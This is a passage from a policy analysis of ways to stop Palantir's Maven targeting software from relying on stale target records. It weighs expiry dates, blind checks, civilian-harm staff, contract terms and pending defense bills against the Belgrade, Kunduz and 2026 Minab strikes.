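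A sensible compromise would be for Maven to send the DIA a change request automatically and hold the target until the agency answers. The DIA would keep control of its data, but it was already behind on reviews and the requests would lengthen its queue, so it would have to handle those about sites on current target lists first.

### Expiry dates, and dates on the screen

American rules already require an age limit for the intelligence behind a target, but each command sets its own, and staff can ignore it. A stricter version would have the software block a target if nobody had recently established what the building was for. Commanders could still override the block, but only in their own names and one target at a time.

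A one-year limit on the age of records would take about 2,000 hours of work a year for a list of 1,000 sites, at two hours a check. That is roughly one analyst's working year. In the earlier illustration, 0.5 percent of sites change use each year, so a list of 1,000 seven-year-old records contains about 34 stale ones. With a one-year limit and checks spread evenly through the year, the average record would be six months old and only two or three would be stale. A three-year limit would need a third of the work and leave seven or eight stale records. These figures assume that every check gets the right answer, and they cover only a target list, while the full database surely holds many more sites.

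The period before an entry expires has to start from the last check on the building's use. If reviews that didn't check its use also restarted that period, the Minab entry might never have expired.

An easier step is to show the age and origin of the evidence beside each target, such as "Repair shop, inferred from trucks in a 2012 satellite picture." This would probably have helped in the Belgrade case, where reviewers had no warning in the folder that the location was an estimate. It is less clear that it would have helped at Minab, where staff reportedly bypassed warnings displayed by the databases. If most targets on a map carry an old date, users will soon stop noticing the dates.

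### Linking notes to the official record

Software could attach analysts' notes, such as the 2019 one about the Minab school, to the nearest target record, so that anyone who opened the record would see them.

Many notes would be wrong, but the notes as a whole would still help reviewers decide where to look. Suppose analysts have left notes on 100 of the 1,000 records and only 20 of the notes are right. Checking all 100 at two hours each would take 200 hours and find 20 errors, or ten hours per error, compared with about 59 hours per error when checking records at random. The harder problem is probably secrecy, since agencies may keep some databases separate to protect their sources. Even then, a notice that another system holds newer information about the site, with no further detail, would be enough to prompt a question.

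According to The Decoder, the Pentagon announced an initiative on agentic AI, software that carries out tasks in several steps, after the Los Angeles Times reported on the unlinked systems. The initiative may help connect old databases, but an agent can read only the systems it has permission to open.

### One check that uses no inherited data

Extra reviewers add little if they all read the same folder. One reviewer could instead receive the coordinates without the old entry, its function code or Maven's ranking, and write down what is there now. For the workshop, an analyst with a recent picture and a list of local clinics would write "clinic", and the software would report the conflict with the old entry.

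The closest thing in current doctrine is vetting by the intelligence agencies, which is optional and starts from the command's own description of the target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the command asked for vetting.

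A blind check takes about two hours per fixed target and can raise false alarms, because a barracks and a dormitory can look alike from above. It also needs sources besides satellite pictures, which would not have identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

### Minimum review times and civilian-harm staff

A minimum review time would stop people from approving targets in seconds, but they could let the time pass without looking at anything new. Laboratory studies of forced delays have been discouraging. Having more time also did not prevent the mistaken strikes in Kunduz, where the crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes, or in Belgrade, where several offices had weeks to look at the target.

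The rule might do more good by limiting the number of targets. If every target needed 30 minutes of review, 50 people working a 12-hour shift could approve at most 1,200 targets, and a commander who wanted more would have to find more reviewers. This limit may hamper military operations less than commanders fear. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war in Iran had not supported this view.

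Michigan Public reports that before the cuts, civilian-harm teams helped draw up no-strike lists, told commanders where many civilians lived and helped confirm that sites were military. Human Rights Watch lists these teams and the use of several intelligence sources among the safeguards that had improved American targeting in recent years.

Restoring the Pentagon's earlier staffing would mean refilling roughly 150 posts. If each check takes two hours, a team of ten at CENTCOM could check 60 targets in a 12-hour shift and a list of 1,000 in 17 shifts, which is feasible during a long build-up to a war. A single specialist would need 167 shifts.

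### Contracts that assign data duties

Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the Army, according to Toh's *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025). The contract is therefore one of the few places where the government can assign responsibility for handling old data. The contract could require Palantir to keep and display the date of each piece of evidence, and to tell the military if users expect checks that the software does not perform. The military could commit to supplying recent imagery and answering change requests by a deadline.

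The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires intelligence agencies to write template contract terms on data rights and on making systems easier to connect but, as Toh points out, does not require agencies to use them. The act also requires a standard way of assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Testers could include records known to be outdated and measure how many a model flags.

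If a contract penalizes a company for every stale record it misses but not for false alarms, the company has a reason to flag almost everything, and staff would soon learn to dismiss its flags. The contract should set targets for both missed records and false alarms.

### What Congress has proposed

The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would bring targeting aids under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons. The directive would then cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, favors oversight but thinks it will be hard to loosen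 the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

The House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* says the Pentagon would also have to set requirements for testing, human involvement and auditability. It would have to require "rapid revalidation" of the AI systems, not the targets. Maven shows why this is needed, since its makers changed it dozens of times in under seven months. A separate program would track AI incidents, making it easier to learn whether software had contributed to a bad strike.

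The Senate committee's version, approved on 10 June, stresses human judgment and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The bill's best-known provision, the hold on most of Hegseth's travel money, covers the investigations of three 2025 strikes in Yemen as well as Minab, according to *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into iran school bombing* (Federal Times, 2026). The hold would get lawmakers information but would not change how anyone checks a target.

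None of these provisions, as the published summaries describe them, sets an age limit for target records, a minimum review time or a number of civilian-harm staff. The Pentagon could meet an auditability rule by keeping good logs of people approving old entries. The committee provisions may also change or disappear, as often happens when the two chambers negotiate a compromise. A new text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and comes with a joint explanatory statement, which usually accompanies such a compromise.

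### The proposals tested on three strikes

The table gives a verdict on whether each measure would have stopped the strike if it had been in force at the time. The verdicts are judgments based on the published accounts, and the hours come from the illustrations above.

| Measure | Belgrade, 1999 | Kunduz, 2015 | Minab, 2026 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's new checks | Probably, with a current public map | Only if someone entered the aim point | Probably, if staff acted on the flag | False alarms, perhaps 100 per 1,000 targets |
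| Expiry dates | Only if embassy entries expired too | No | Probably, unless a commander overrode the block | 2,000 hours a year per 1,000 targets |
| Age and origin on screen | Probably | No | Perhaps | Little staff time |
| Linked notes | Perhaps, through the 1997 report | No | Probably | Two hours per note |
| Check with no inherited data | Yes, if it went beyond satellite pictures | Yes, if someone compared the aim point with the no-strike list | Very probably | Two hours per fixed target, minutes for an aim point |
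| Minimum review time | No | No | Perhaps | Fewer targets per day |
| Civilian-harm staff | Perhaps | Perhaps, if one was on duty that night | Probably, if they reached the site | About 150 posts |
| Data duties in contracts | No | No | Only indirectly | Money, and possibly too many flags |

Only the check that uses no inherited data has a good chance of stopping all three. Most of the other measures would not have stopped the Kunduz strike, because the hospital's record was already correct.

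### Does checking AI with AI make things worse?

Several of these measures use more software to catch errors that software helped spread. Critics can fairly object that this deepens the military's dependence on software. An aid that flags too few stale records can leave more errors than no aid. If Maven both proposes a target and re-examines it, one mistake in matching data to a place could affect both steps. Toh also warns that licensing a company's system gives the military less reason to build its own skill in analyzing intelligence.

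Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after its introduction. This does not show that AI caused the rise, because the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began. But given this record, anyone who promises that the new checks will reduce civilian deaths should have to produce evidence.

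The best argument for automating checks of target records is that people can't do them alone at the present scale. Maven helped the military strike ten times as many targets in the first 24 hours as it could have without the system, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If each strike had needed a two-hour check, 50 reviewers working 12-hour shifts would have taken 45 days. A program can compare thousands of records with new pictures overnight.

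Commanders could also attack fewer targets, so the scale of the campaign does not by itself justify more software. But a program that flagged doubtful records would help even with a much smaller list.

The reply works for software that prompts people to look at a building. It is much weaker if commanders treat a target as cleared because the software raised no flag. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendations, and they can learn this only if somebody regularly checks the targets the machine did not flag.

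In the earlier example, the image-comparison program left 876 of 1,000 targets unflagged, and seven of those had stale records. Suppose analysts blind-checked 100 of the unflagged targets, chosen at random, which would take 200 hours. They would miss all seven stale records about 43 percent of the time, so a command would have to combine the results from several lists before it could conclude much from a sample with no stale records.
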